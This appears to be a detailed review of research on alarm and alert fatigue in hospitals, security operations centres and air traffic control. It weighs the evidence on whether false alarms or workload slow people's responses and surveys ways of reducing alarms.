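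Nurses' accounts of their own behavior may also be unreliable. Many of the Dutch nurses said they respond faster when parents are in the room, whereas the Philadelphia video showed slower responses when family was present. Both could be true because the units and patients differed, but only the Philadelphia result comes from observing nurses.

### Emergency departments in Sweden

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 85% were technical alarms, for problems such as a loose electrode. The researchers had no video, so they measured how long staff took to confirm an alarm on the monitor. The median was 11 seconds for severe alarms, such as those for a stopped heart, and 132 seconds for less severe ones.

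Staff took longer to confirm alarms in busier hours, and they seem to have prioritized the severe ones. The median time to confirm an alarm rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour for severe alarms, and for every 4.8 additional alarms an hour for less severe ones. There were about 250 more technical alarms an hour in the afternoon than at 5 a.m. If the relation is linear, an increase of that size would add about 2 seconds to the median for severe alarms and 52 seconds for less severe ones.

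Alarm fatigue could explain this, but hours with many alarms also tend to have many patients, and the researchers did not measure how many alarms each nurse received or how many were false. Confirming an alarm is also different from attending to a patient, since someone may press the button to stop the noise without looking at the patient, or treat the patient first and press it afterward.

The researchers also interviewed 20 staff members. A nurse with eight years' experience mentioned the boy who cried wolf and said that after hearing an alarm many times for nothing, you think the next one is nothing too. Some interviewees thought that this delayed responses to clinical alarms. Others believed that staff still reacted quickly to the severe ones, and the confirmation times support this. A physician said that because the whole team can hear the alarms, the assistant nurse and the physician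 may each assume that someone else will respond when the nurse is away.

### Reported deaths

In 1974, ECRI reported that a patient was burned after a nurse ignored the alarm on a hypothermia machine. Ali and Alharbi describe this as the first reported incident of alarm fatigue. The best-known figures come from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals and issued an alert about medical device alarms in 2013. It had recorded 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which were fatal. The Commission named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor.

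Hospitals' reporting of such events to the Joint Commission is mostly voluntary. An event is counted only if someone notices that an alarm went unanswered, connects this with the harm to the patient, and decides to report it. A death is much more likely to lead to an investigation than an episode from which the patient recovers, which probably explains why 82% of the recorded events were fatal. The share of deaths among all late responses that harm patients is probably lower.

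The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Why alarm fatigue is dangerous for nurses and patients* cites more than 560 alarm-related deaths that the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, reported between 2005 and 2008. That is around 140 a year, compared with about 23 a year in the Joint Commission's figures. Alarms can't have become six times safer in so short a time. The two bodies collect different reports, and either could have missed many deaths.

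"Alarm-related" is also a much wider category than alarm fatigue. The contributing factors that the newspaper attributes to the Joint Commission include overly tight alarm limits and electrodes that cause false alarms, both of which could well wear nurses down. But they also include staff being unable to hear an alarm or tell where it is coming from, which is a different problem from ignoring it.

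Even in a single case, investigators can find it hard to tell whether nurses missed an alarm because of alarm fatigue. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* describes a patient who died after staff failed to respond to alarms for a low heart rate. The nurses did not recall hearing the alarms, so the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programs, concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. The nurses may have stopped noticing a sound they heard all day, but they may also have been too far away to hear it or absorbed in other work.

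In *Nurses' Clinical Alarm–Related Behaviors and Their Associated Factors* (2026), 62.9% of 434 nurses in Malawi said their institution had had an alarm-related adverse event in the previous two years. This figure doesn't show what share of institutions or patients were affected, since dozens of nurses at one hospital may have been reporting the same event.

None of these sources gives the number of emergencies in which an alarm sounded, so their death counts can't be converted into a rate. The editorial *Alarm fatigue* notes that death remains uncommon compared with the number of people exposed to frequent alarms in hospitals. This suggests that the average patient's risk is low, but most patients never have an emergency that depends on someone answering an alarm, so the comparison doesn't show the risk for those who do.

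Researchers would need to record many actionable alarms to estimate directly how often nurses answer them too late. The 2017 Philadelphia study found only 50 in 551 hours of video. Even if nurses had answered all 50 in time, the true rate of late responses could still be as high as about 6%.

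## Alert fatigue among security analysts

Security analysts often receive more alerts than nurses do, and a smaller share of those alerts need action, but researchers know less about how analysts respond. Analysts are harder to study because dismissing an alert unread takes only a click, whereas a camera can record when a nurse reaches a bed, and because SOCs seldom show their records to outsiders. Researchers have documented rule writers muting noisy rules and analysts taking shortcuts with familiar alerts, often for good reasons. In one experiment, people who received a higher share of false alerts took longer over each one but did not clearly miss more attacks.

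### Skipping, batching and muting

An analyst who has more alerts than they have time to investigate can skip the less urgent ones, close similar alerts as a group, mute the rule that triggers them, or focus mainly on the tools that have proved reliable.

Some SOCs receive so many alerts that analysts have to skip most of them. The nine-member SOC that Yang and colleagues studied faced about 2,300 hours of possible investigations a day, so its analysts must have skipped most alerts. This is an inference from alert counts, which don't show which alerts they skipped. According to the press report *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), hackers who broke into the retailer Neiman Marcus set off almost 60,000 alarms, which staff ignored because they took them for false positives. The account is secondhand and provides no log or interview that a reader could check.

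Closing alerts in batches makes sense when they share one cause, such as a scheduled scan. But an analyst who closes 50 similar alerts after opening only one is assuming, perhaps wrongly, that the other 49 are the same. A SOC's case records would show how often analysts do this, but outsiders are unlikely to see them. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) notes that outsiders can hardly find current information on how SOCs work internally.

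Muting is easier to study because rules are text files, and public collections of rules record every change. *The Exclusion Ratchet* traces nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of more than 3,000 detection rules. A maintainer usually mutes a rule by adding an exclusion, which keeps the rule from firing in one circumstance. In 2022, for example, a rule that detects the deletion of important Windows tasks was firing whenever Microsoft's Defender antivirus upgraded itself. A maintainer excluded all deletions by machine accounts, which belong to computers rather than people. This stopped the false alarms, but the rule would also miss an attacker who deleted the tasks through such an account.

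The alternatives to an exclusion are mostly worse. Maintainers rarely have the authority to remove the harmless program, and the log may lack the information a more precise rule would need to distinguish it from an attack. Lowering the alert's priority doesn't reduce the number of alerts, and deleting the rule removes all the protection it provided.

Exclusions therefore accumulate. Maintainers added them 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 87% were still in force after three years. They lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection covering a particular attack technique. An attacker's program without special privileges could match 64% of the exclusions based on a file's name or location just by using the right filename.

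These figures come from change records, which are better evidence than recollection, but they describe people who maintain rules for many organizations, not analysts working through a queue. A SOC may review its private exclusions more carefully or less carefully than these maintainers do. In a hand-checked sample, about 17% of the changes flagged by the software that searched for exclusions were not exclusions. An old exclusion may also still be valid, since Defender, for example, still upgrades itself.

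Muting a rule also has different effects from alert fatigue. A good exclusion raises the rule's PPV for everyone who uses it, but nobody sees the alerts that an exclusion suppresses. A fatigued analyst misses one alert at a time, and a colleague may still notice it.

### Shortcuts with familiar alerts

In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) recorded five interns at a commercial SOC as they investigated alerts and thought aloud. The interns worked as tier-1 analysts and had about three months' experience. The researchers took 178 alerts about harmless activity or unsuccessful attacks from the SOC's own data and created 22 more by replaying the traffic of ten attacks into its sensors. Two interns investigated each alert separately, which gave 400 investigations.

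A structured investigation would cover four kinds of information. The table gives the share of investigations in which the interns considered each.

| Information | Alerts from successful attacks | Other alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the alert concerns the SOC at all | 80% | 49% |
| Related or earlier alerts | 50% | 48% |
| What the internal machine was doing | 98% | 97% |
| Evidence about the attack or attacker | 89% | 54% |

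The interns took a median of eight steps to investigate an alert from a successful attack and four for any other alert. They evidently put more work into the alerts that mattered, though part of the difference may be that a real attack leaves more to find.

The interns often looked for a quick reason to stop investigating familiar alerts. One began investigating a scan alert by checking whether the other machine had replied, hoping to find a failed connection and dismiss the alert. In 24 investigations, interns dismissed the alert because the log showed a "404", the web's code for a missing page. That is usually a sound reason, since a machine can't download malware from a page that doesn't exist.

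The shortcuts are riskier when they depend on memory. Interns often said that an alert was common, but with one exception, nobody searched the records to see how often it had fired before. An analyst who remembers password-guessing alerts as routine could easily dismiss the kind Yang and colleagues found, where the guessing came from a compromised server inside the network.

Kersten and colleagues attribute the uneven investigations partly to disorderly working methods. One intern switched eight times between opening logs and checking whether an address was malicious. Inexperience could equally explain this, and nothing in the experiment links it to fatigue. Each session contained only 20 alerts, and 11% of the alerts came from successful attacks, compared with about 0.01% at Yang and colleagues' SOC. Having to speak aloud may also have made the interns more thorough than they would be alone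 at the end of a shift.

### Correct decisions that analysts can't explain

In April 2025, Moosmann and colleagues tested more experienced people, 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe. The analysts had 30 minutes to judge whether six of their SOC's past alarms were true or false and write down why. They used their normal tools but could not consult colleagues or AI systems.

| Case | Listed as | Correct decisions (of 12) | Correct explanations |
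|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic that the firewall permits | False | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's control server | True | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | False | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated data packets on a Wi-Fi network | False | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script, already quarantined | True | 10 | 4 |

The analysts got 60 of 72 decisions right (83%), but the researchers accepted the analysts' explanation in only 22 of those 60, although their case-by-case counts add up to 23. They conclude that the analysts relied more on intuition, experience or rules of thumb than on explicit reasoning.

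The analysts' 83% score is less impressive than it looks, because someone who called every alarm false would have scored 67%. The analysts did worse on the two true alarms, which mattered more. Of the 24 decisions about them, four were wrong, and one analyst left a case unanswered. The answer key is also in some doubt. The paper lists the Windows connection check as a false alarm but describes it in a footnote as a true one, because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts' score falls to 75%.

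In some of the written answers, analysts relied on the security software's assessment. One wrote that an action "was prevented, it is OK", and others justified calling the script malicious by noting that the software had flagged it. Trusting the software was often reasonable, since it had stopped both attacks. But a blocked connection to a control server can mean that the machine is already infected, so analysts still need to investigate after a block.

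Analysts were more reserved about AI. In a questionnaire before the exercise, five said they used it but felt unsafe doing so, and seven said they did not use it. These are self-reports from 12 people, and their SOC had no AI tools of its own at the time.

The weak explanations may not reflect poor judgment. The analysts had about five minutes per case, which most said was too short, and Moosmann and colleagues concede that some may have known the reason but expressed it badly. In an earlier experiment they describe, four analysts took a median of ten minutes per alert and made 36 of 40 decisions correctly. Still, when participants complained of missing information, it was usually in the logs or the SOC's list of machines, but they could not find it in time. More years in the job did not reliably help, and an analyst with over ten years of IT experience gave some of the weakest explanations.

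If an analyst correctly dismisses an alarm but can't say why, colleagues have no reasoning to check. That could matter when the usual explanation for the alarm no longer holds. Everyone in the study worked through the same cases under the same conditions, so the study can't show whether more false alarms would have made their decisions worse.

### Layman and Roden's experiment

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, varied the share of false alerts directly. In 2019, they recruited 52 people at the University of North Carolina Wilmington to play a junior analyst who decides which alerts to escalate. They excluded the data of one participant who answered a check question incorrectly, leaving 51.

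All the alerts concerned "impossible travel", in which one user logs in from two places too far apart for the time between the logins. *Cry Wolf*, Roden and Layman's 2020 paper, gives examples of these alerts. In one true alert, a user logged in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart, through ordinary internet providers in both cities. In one false alert, the logins came from London and a mobile network in Miami, 54 minutes apart. The innocent explanation is that an American traveler's phone was still connecting through its home network.

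Participants received a guide to such explanations, a table of travel times and five practice alerts. They then judged 50 scored alerts at their own pace. Half the alerts were false for 25 people, while 43 of the 50 (86%) were false for the other 26. Nobody told the participants the share of false alerts or whether their answers were right.

| | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity (share of true alerts escalated) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
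| Median precision (share of escalated alerts that were true) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Mean time per alert | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| Mean share of all decisions that were right | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in sensitivity was not. The two groups were equally confident and reported similar workload and frustration.

The change in base rate alone would produce most of the fall in precision. On average, the first group had a sensitivity of 0.78 and a precision of 0.80. Escalating 78% of 25 true alerts means 19.5 alerts, and a precision of 0.80 then implies about 4.9 escalated false alerts, or 19.5% of the 25 false alerts. Someone who escalated at the same rates with 7 true and 43 false alerts would escalate about 5.5 true ones and 8.4 false ones, for a precision of roughly 0.39.

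The published averages are not exactly consistent, and a calculation from the share of correct decisions predicts an even lower precision for the second group. The first group was right about 75% of all alerts and 78% of the true ones, which implies that it escalated about 28% of the false ones. At the same rates, the second group's precision would be 0.31. Its actual precision had a median of 0.33 and a mean of 0.42, about as good as either calculation predicts. The same method implies that the second group escalated only about 23% of its false alerts.

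Layman and Roden suggest that an intrusion detection system with "only" 50% false alerts would make analysts significantly more accurate. It would certainly make more of their escalations correct, which would save senior analysts work. But both groups made the right decision about three-quarters of the time, so the experiment provides no evidence that false alerts impaired their judgment.

The longer time per alert is harder to discount. People who see few true alerts may take longer to learn what one looks like, or hesitate before dismissing an alert that could be an attack. One participant in the 86% group admitted escalating many doubtful alerts to avoid missing a threat.

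The way the groups were formed may also explain the gap in time between them. Layman and Roden describe the assignment as random, but Roden (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, a thesis on the same experiment, reports that he put an entire class of 20 students into the 50% group by mistake. To even out the numbers, he put most of the other participants into the 86% group, including most of the 11 who had volunteered in response to an email or a personal request rather than through a class. The volunteers averaged 23.6 minutes on the task, compared with 16.7 for all participants. If all 11 were in the 86% group, the remaining students in that group averaged about 16 minutes, two minutes more than the 50% group. More than half of the gap would then come from who was in each group.

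The sensitivity result depends on which alerts are counted as true. In his thesis, Roden counted only two of the second group's 50 alerts as true, so 96% were false. By that count, the second group caught 98% of true alerts on average and the first group 84%, and he concluded that frequent false alerts may make analysts better at noticing unusual activity. The later paper counted seven alerts as true, and the second group's average fell to 69%. If those seven include the thesis's two, participants escalated only about 57% of the other five. With only seven true alerts per person, each one changes a participant's sensitivity by 14 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real decline.

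Roden classed only two of the 52 participants as having cybersecurity experience, and both were in the 50% group. He recruited 41 of the participants from two university courses, in return for course credit or a place in a prize draw, and suspected that some of the students had rushed. The typical participant finished in under 20 minutes and could learn which alerts were false only by working it out from the guide. The experiment was too short, and gave participants too little experience of false alarms, to be a good test of alert fatigue.

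### Forty minutes of watching

Analysts may also miss attacks because they can't concentrate for long enough. The ability to keep watching for rare signals, which psychologists call vigilance, tends to decline over time. *Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) tested it at an American Air Force base with 24 paid volunteers from the base and the local population.

The volunteers watched columns of network addresses for 40 minutes. Whenever the display updated, new addresses appeared at the top and the older ones moved down. A volunteer had three seconds to press a key if a new address and its port number (which identifies a channel on the machine) matched a pair already in the column. The display updated 8 or 16 times a minute, and a match appeared in 5% or 20% of updates. Each of the four combinations had six volunteers, who detected these shares of the matches:

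| | Match in 20% of updates | Match in 5% of updates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 updates a minute | 89% | 89% |
| 16 updates a minute | 77% | 56% |

Rare matches were harder to detect only when the display was fast, but this interaction narrowly missed statistical significance. Across all four groups, detection stayed at about 80% for the first 30 minutes and dropped to 69% in the last ten minutes.

Sawyer and colleagues therefore recommend 30-minute shifts for this kind of work, but the evidence for that particular limit is thin. In the group with slow updates and rare matches, detection fell from 96% to 75% in the last ten minutes. Each of the six volunteers in that group had only four matches to find in that time, so the drop amounts to five more misses. The group with fast updates and frequent matches showed no decline. The researchers also did not test whether a break would have restored performance.

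They also warn that an attacker could flood a network with harmless events that trigger alerts, so that real attacks make up a smaller share of alerts and analysts miss more of them. If the pattern in the table holds for alerts, this tactic would work best against analysts who already have to work fast.

The task resembled monitoring raw traffic more than triage. No detector had selected the events, so the volunteers had no alarms to distrust. The researchers acknowledge that software could have found the matches. Tier-1 analysts can also usually spend more than a few seconds on an alert and look up more information. The experiment therefore supports the idea that cyber defenders can lose concentration within an hour, but it is not evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

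### The Target breach

The 2013 theft of customer data from the American retailer Target is a well-known case of unanswered security warnings. The most detailed official account is *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff. In November and December 2013, attackers broke into Target's network, stole the financial and personal information of as many as 110 million customers, and moved it to a server in Eastern Europe.

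Senate staff found no indication that Target had responded to warnings that someone was installing malware on its system, Chiacu reported for Reuters. Target also ignored other automated warnings, which revealed how the attackers would carry the data out. The staff relied on media reports and published expert analyses instead of investigating the network themselves. According to CBS News' *Senate report details Target's missed chances to stop data breach*, they acknowledged that the full story might not emerge until Target finished its own forensic examination. They therefore worded their findings carefully, and Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014) quotes the charge that Target "possibly failed" to take several opportunities to prevent the breach.

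The claim that alert fatigue caused Target's inaction is an inference, supported mainly by expert comments to Reuters. *Target ignored its own warning system* reports that these experts said staff might understandably ignore malware alerts from FireEye, Target's detection system. FireEye could delete malware automatically, but Bloomberg, citing two people who audited FireEye's role after the attack, reported that Target's security team had turned this function off beforehand. Two of the experts said the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the system was known for mistaking harmless data for malware and could halt a company's email and web traffic.

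This shows that many customers did not trust FireEye to act alone, but not that they ignored its alerts. A team that turns off automatic deletion has decided that a person should judge each case. The alerts then matter more, because nothing will happen unless someone acts on them.

Attributing the inaction to fatigue would require knowing how many alerts the team was receiving, how many had been false, who saw the malware warnings and how they interpreted them. Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, told the committee that the company was asking hard questions, with hindsight, about "the judgments that were made at that time". His words suggest that someone considered the evidence and reached the wrong conclusion. Fatigue may have influenced that judgment, but so may a poor understanding of the alerts or uncertainty about who was responsible for acting on them.

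## Whether false alarms or workload slow the response

An analyst who receives 200 alerts a day, 190 of them false, may be slow to answer the next one because so many were false or because there were so many. A better detector would help if false alarms are the cause, and a second analyst would help if the cause is workload. Most field studies can't separate the two causes, because a detector that gives more false alarms usually gives more alarms in total. Laboratory experiments show that false alarms can change behavior on their own. On wards and in SOCs, however, workload is at least as good an explanation for slow responses. One study of air traffic controllers who received many false alerts found that their responses were not slower.

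### Four explanations and what they predict

Learned distrust, or the cry-wolf effect, occurs when people respond less to alarms because they have found that most are false. Habituation is a weakening response to any signal that repeats often, true or false, much as people stop hearing a clock tick. Overload means there is more work than time, so some alarms have to wait. The rare-target effect is a tendency to overlook things that seldom appear, which matters when someone has to search an alert's details for signs of an attack.

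Suppose a team receives 1,000 alarms a week, 900 of them false. The table shows what each explanation predicts if true alarms replace 400 of the false ones, and if the total falls to 500 with 90% still false.

| Explanation | 1,000 alarms, 500 false | 500 alarms, 450 false |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distrust | Faster and more frequent responses, once people notice | No change |
| Habituation | No change | Faster and more frequent responses |
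| Overload | No change, or slower responses because true alarms take more work | Faster and more frequent responses |
| Rare-target effect | Fewer misses, but slower dismissals | No change in the share missed |

Neither change is likely to happen on its own. A hospital can't replace false alarms with true ones unless it has more emergencies. It can remove false alarms, but if it removes 500, then 400 of the remaining 500 are false. This halves the volume and doubles the PPV from 10% to 20%, so all four explanations predict an improvement. Hiring a second nurse comes closer to the right-hand column, since each nurse then hears about half the alarms with the same share false, but each nurse also has half as many patients.

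### Reminders in New York clinics

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested whether alert fatigue comes from overload or from habituation, which they call desensitization. They used the electronic records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centers in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders, such as that a patient was due for a flu vaccine, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and practically none of the drug warnings.

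The researchers measured overload by each clinician's number of patients and visits in a year, the number of illnesses the patients had, and the number of alerts per visit. They also counted repeats, meaning alerts that went to the same clinician about the same patient more than once in a year. They used repeats as a proxy for false alarms because they could not judge more than a million alerts one by one. The table gives the results for reminders, adjusted for the other measures.

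| Difference between clinicians | Rate of accepting reminders |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Repeats make up five percentage points more of the reminders | 10% lower |
| 100 more visits a year | 1% higher (not significant) |
| One more drug warning per visit | 91% higher |

Ancker and colleagues take this as support for the overload explanation, but they count uninformative alerts as part of the load. The result for repeated reminders fits learned distrust just as well, and they themselves mention probability matching. Cause and effect could also run the other way. If a reminder keeps coming back until someone accepts it, clinicians who accept few reminders will see more repeats.

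The 30% drop may occur because clinicians have time for only so many reminders. A clinician who gets three reminders a visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the estimate implies that the acceptance rate falls to 14%. The clinician then accepts 0.56 per visit, almost the same number as before. The drop could also occur because the extra reminders are less useful.

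The number of visits made no measurable difference, but this is weak evidence against overload. Visits per year measure how much a clinician works at these clinics, and a part-time doctor can be as rushed as a full-time one. The result for drug warnings is harder to reconcile with overload, since more warnings should leave less time for reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that it reflects an unmeasured difference between patients, such as the number of drugs they take.

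To test habituation, the researchers followed six new reminders for at least six months each. If clinicians had become habituated, acceptance should have started high and then declined. Only the reminder for flu vaccination in patients over 65 showed this pattern, and many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly before declining, and the remaining three had no clear trend. This counts against habituation to a particular reminder, but clinicians who see thousands of reminders a year may have stopped noticing the format long before a new one appeared.

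In an earlier trial by Embi and Leonard (2012), which Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The clinicians may have habituated to the alerts, or they may have learned that few of the flagged patients were suitable.

Ancker and colleagues also describe a hospital that retired irrelevant drug alerts, after which pharmacists overrode 86% of alerts instead of 93%. The rate could have fallen this much without the pharmacists paying more attention. If they had kept accepting exactly the same alerts as before, retiring half of the total would have had the same effect.

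### Rare attacks in an inbox

Airport screeners search X-ray images for weapons that almost never appear. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarizes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. At the lower rate, they also looked at fewer objects in each image and decided faster that it contained no target. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% of images or fewer contain one.

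Haste doesn't fully explain these misses. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people still missed more targets when targets were rare, although they had to wait before answering. In the paper's own first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. When extra trials with feedback and more frequent targets were mixed in, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary trials. They also took slightly longer to decide that there was no target, 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76.

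Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, looked for the same effect in email. Each participant handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of them (3, 15 or 60) were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer, so each halving of the attack rate reduced accuracy by about the same amount. The number of emails can't explain the difference, because it was the same for everyone. Distrust of false alarms is also an unlikely cause, because participants were looking for attacks among ordinary messages, not answering alarms.

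The experiment was small, with 33 students according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019), a security company's blog post. If a third of them worked at the 1% rate, the result for that rate comes from about 33 attacks in total. Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate it with real emails and attack rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%, and found no significant difference in miss rates. Rarity clearly matters in visual search, but how much it matters when people read email is uncertain.

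Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which a better filter lets fewer attacks through, but people become more likely to miss those that remain because they are rarer. The filter usually still helps. If it cut attacks from 5% of emails to 1%, people would have to miss them at more than five times the previous rate for more attacks to succeed than before. A SOC can also avoid the paradox by removing false alerts instead of true ones, because true alerts then make up a larger share of what analysts see.

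Rarity and workload seem to affect performance differently. In Sawyer's (2015) dissertation experiments on driving, cyberattacks and battlefield decisions, people were less accurate when targets were rarer and tended to be slower when doing more tasks at once. Workload may also affect accuracy, since UAlbany, a university in New York State, reports that multitasking makes people worse at detecting phishing emails.

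The two can also combine. In the study by Sawyer and colleagues, the volunteers watching network addresses had trouble with rare matches only when the display was fast. They rated the fast display as more demanding than the slow one (60 versus 48 on a 100-point scale). The rarity of matches made no significant difference to their ratings, so people may not notice that it is making their task harder.

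### Air traffic controllers

A conflict alert warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are on course to come too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues expected to find a cry-wolf effect. They examined radar tracks and controllers' behavior around 495 alerts to determine whether each alert was true and how the controller responded. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%.

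Centers with more false alerts also had more alerts that got no response. Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones, or that controllers at those centers responded more slowly, so the unanswered alerts alone do not show a cry-wolf effect. The team's conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers five facilities and has slightly different totals (497 alerts, 47% false). It also reports that aircraft did not come too close to each other more often where a larger share of alerts were false.

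This is the strongest evidence against a general cry-wolf effect, because it concerns professionals at work and separates true alerts from false ones. However, about 42% of alerts were true even where false alerts were most common. Getty and colleagues' laboratory participants still mostly responded quickly when only 39% of alarms were true, so their results give little reason to expect much of a slowdown here. A comparison of five facilities could also miss a moderate effect.

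Controllers also have the advantage of watching the traffic themselves. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. When an alert does tell them something new, they can probably check it quickly because both aircraft are already on their screen. The study offers some support for this explanation. When a conflict was harder to visualize, controllers depended more on the system to warn them but complied less with its alerts.

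Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimate a higher share of unnecessary alerts: 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at the centers that handle aircraft between airports. These estimates depend partly on how often and when controllers responded, so they can't show whether controllers ignore alerts that they should answer.

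A tougher test would need a much lower PPV. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts that a West African system produced over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, a PPV of 0.6%. Alerts came about once a day, too rarely to overload anyone, so if controllers there responded slowly, distrust would be a much better explanation than volume. The evidence on their behavior comes from a survey of 26 controllers, in which 73% said false alerts increased their workload and 38% said they became less aware of the situation. Timing responses would have been of little use because only two alerts were true.

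### Whether nurses and analysts share the advantage

Nurses can sometimes judge a patient's condition without relying on the alarm. A nurse at the bedside can see whether a patient is brushing his teeth or losing consciousness, and an intensive care nurse with one patient may notice a decline before the monitor sounds. A ward nurse with four patients in separate rooms usually can't, but may know which of them is likely to get worse. This could be why nurses in Philadelphia were so quick to reach the few patients who needed help.

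Analysts have less of this advantage, because nobody can watch a large network's traffic the way a controller watches a radar screen. The analysts at Yang and colleagues' SOC were not the ones who noticed the attacks that set off no network alert. Knowing their own network helps analysts judge an alert once it arrives. Layman and Roden describe an experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015) in which such knowledge improved decisions more than general expertise did. But it seldom lets an analyst act before the alert, so the controllers' results probably apply better to intensive care than to a SOC.

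### What each setting can rule out

The clearest evidence for learned distrust comes from the laboratory. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, the number of alarms could not explain why students ignored them, which counts against both overload and habituation. The students also had no image to search, so they could not have overlooked a rare target. The remaining explanations are that they distrusted the alarms or calculated that answering them wasn't worthwhile.

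On hospital wards, the rare-target effect can't explain why a nurse arrives late, because it concerns what people miss once they look. Distrust, habituation and overload remain possible explanations. In Bonafide and colleagues' 2015 study, patients with more nonactionable alarms also had more alarms overall, so all three explanations predicted slower responses. Their 2017 study favors workload, because response times depended on how many patients a nurse had and not on recent nonactionable alarms. However, that study could have missed distrust that nurses had built up over years.

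The New York clinics provide some evidence against habituation to a new reminder, but they can't separate distrust from overload.

In SOCs, the answer differs between alerts that analysts skip and alerts they open. Overload alone can explain why the team at Yang and colleagues' SOC had to skip most alerts, though distrust may still influence which ones they skip. For opened alerts, Layman and Roden's experiment is the best available test because all participants judged the same number of alerts. The group with more false alerts took longer over each one. Volume can't explain that difference, and the rare-target effect would have led to quicker dismissals. But because of how the researchers formed the groups, the experiment doesn't firmly rule out any of the four explanations.

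Interviews with staff don't settle whether false alarms or workload slow the response. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) blamed irrelevant alerts, time pressure and information overload together. One said that the current alerts were ineffective, "so we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". A clinician with so little trust in alerts might score low on a fatigue questionnaire and still miss a true alert.

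### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers would have to independently vary the number of alarms and the share that are true. They could give working analysts 40 or 160 alerts per simulated shift, with 5% or 20% of them true. If responses depended on the share that are true, that would point to distrust or the rare-target effect, and if they depended on the number of alerts, to overload or habituation. True alerts take longer to handle, so analysts should pass them to a colleague at once. Otherwise, the groups with more true alerts would also have more work.

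To tell distrust from the rare-target effect, the researchers could record when analysts open each alert as well as what they decide. Distrust should make analysts open alerts late or not at all, while the rare-target effect should make them open a true alert and quickly dismiss it. To tell overload from habituation, the researchers could change the look of the alerts halfway through for some analysts, which should help only those who have habituated, and take away other duties from the rest, which should help only those who are overloaded.

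The experiment would need about 80 true alerts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed attacks from 20% to 40%. The group with 40 alerts per shift, 5% of them true, would see two true alerts per shift, so it would need about 40 shifts, or more if some analysts miss far more attacks than others. If only 0.01% of alerts were true, the share that Yang and colleagues measured, 80 true alerts would come with about 800,000 others.

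## What has reduced alarm fatigue

Hospitals and SOCs have many ways to reduce the number of alarms, and some remove more than 90% of them. It is much less certain that people then respond faster, because few researchers have measured response times, and there is hardly any evidence that patients or networks come to less harm. A nurse who hears half as many alarms may still take ten minutes to answer one, and switching off a monitor stops its alarms without making the patient safer. A systematic review of 62 articles on clinical alarms found that most attempts to reduce alarms succeeded to some degree, but none of the studies measured alarm fatigue directly.

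### Delays, wider limits and fresh electrodes

A monitor with an alarm delay waits for a set time after a reading crosses the limit and sounds only if the reading is still out of range. This helps because many drops in oxygen level are brief. In Joshi and colleagues' neonatal unit, ten more seconds of delay would have prevented half of the low-oxygen alarms that sounded with no nurse in the room. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that a 15-second delay removes about half of low-oxygen alarms and a 19-second delay about 70%. The drawback is that alarms for real emergencies also sound later.

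A wider limit prevents alarms for patients whose readings hover near the old one. Unlike a delay, it can hide a lasting problem, since readings that stay just inside the new limit never set off the alarm.

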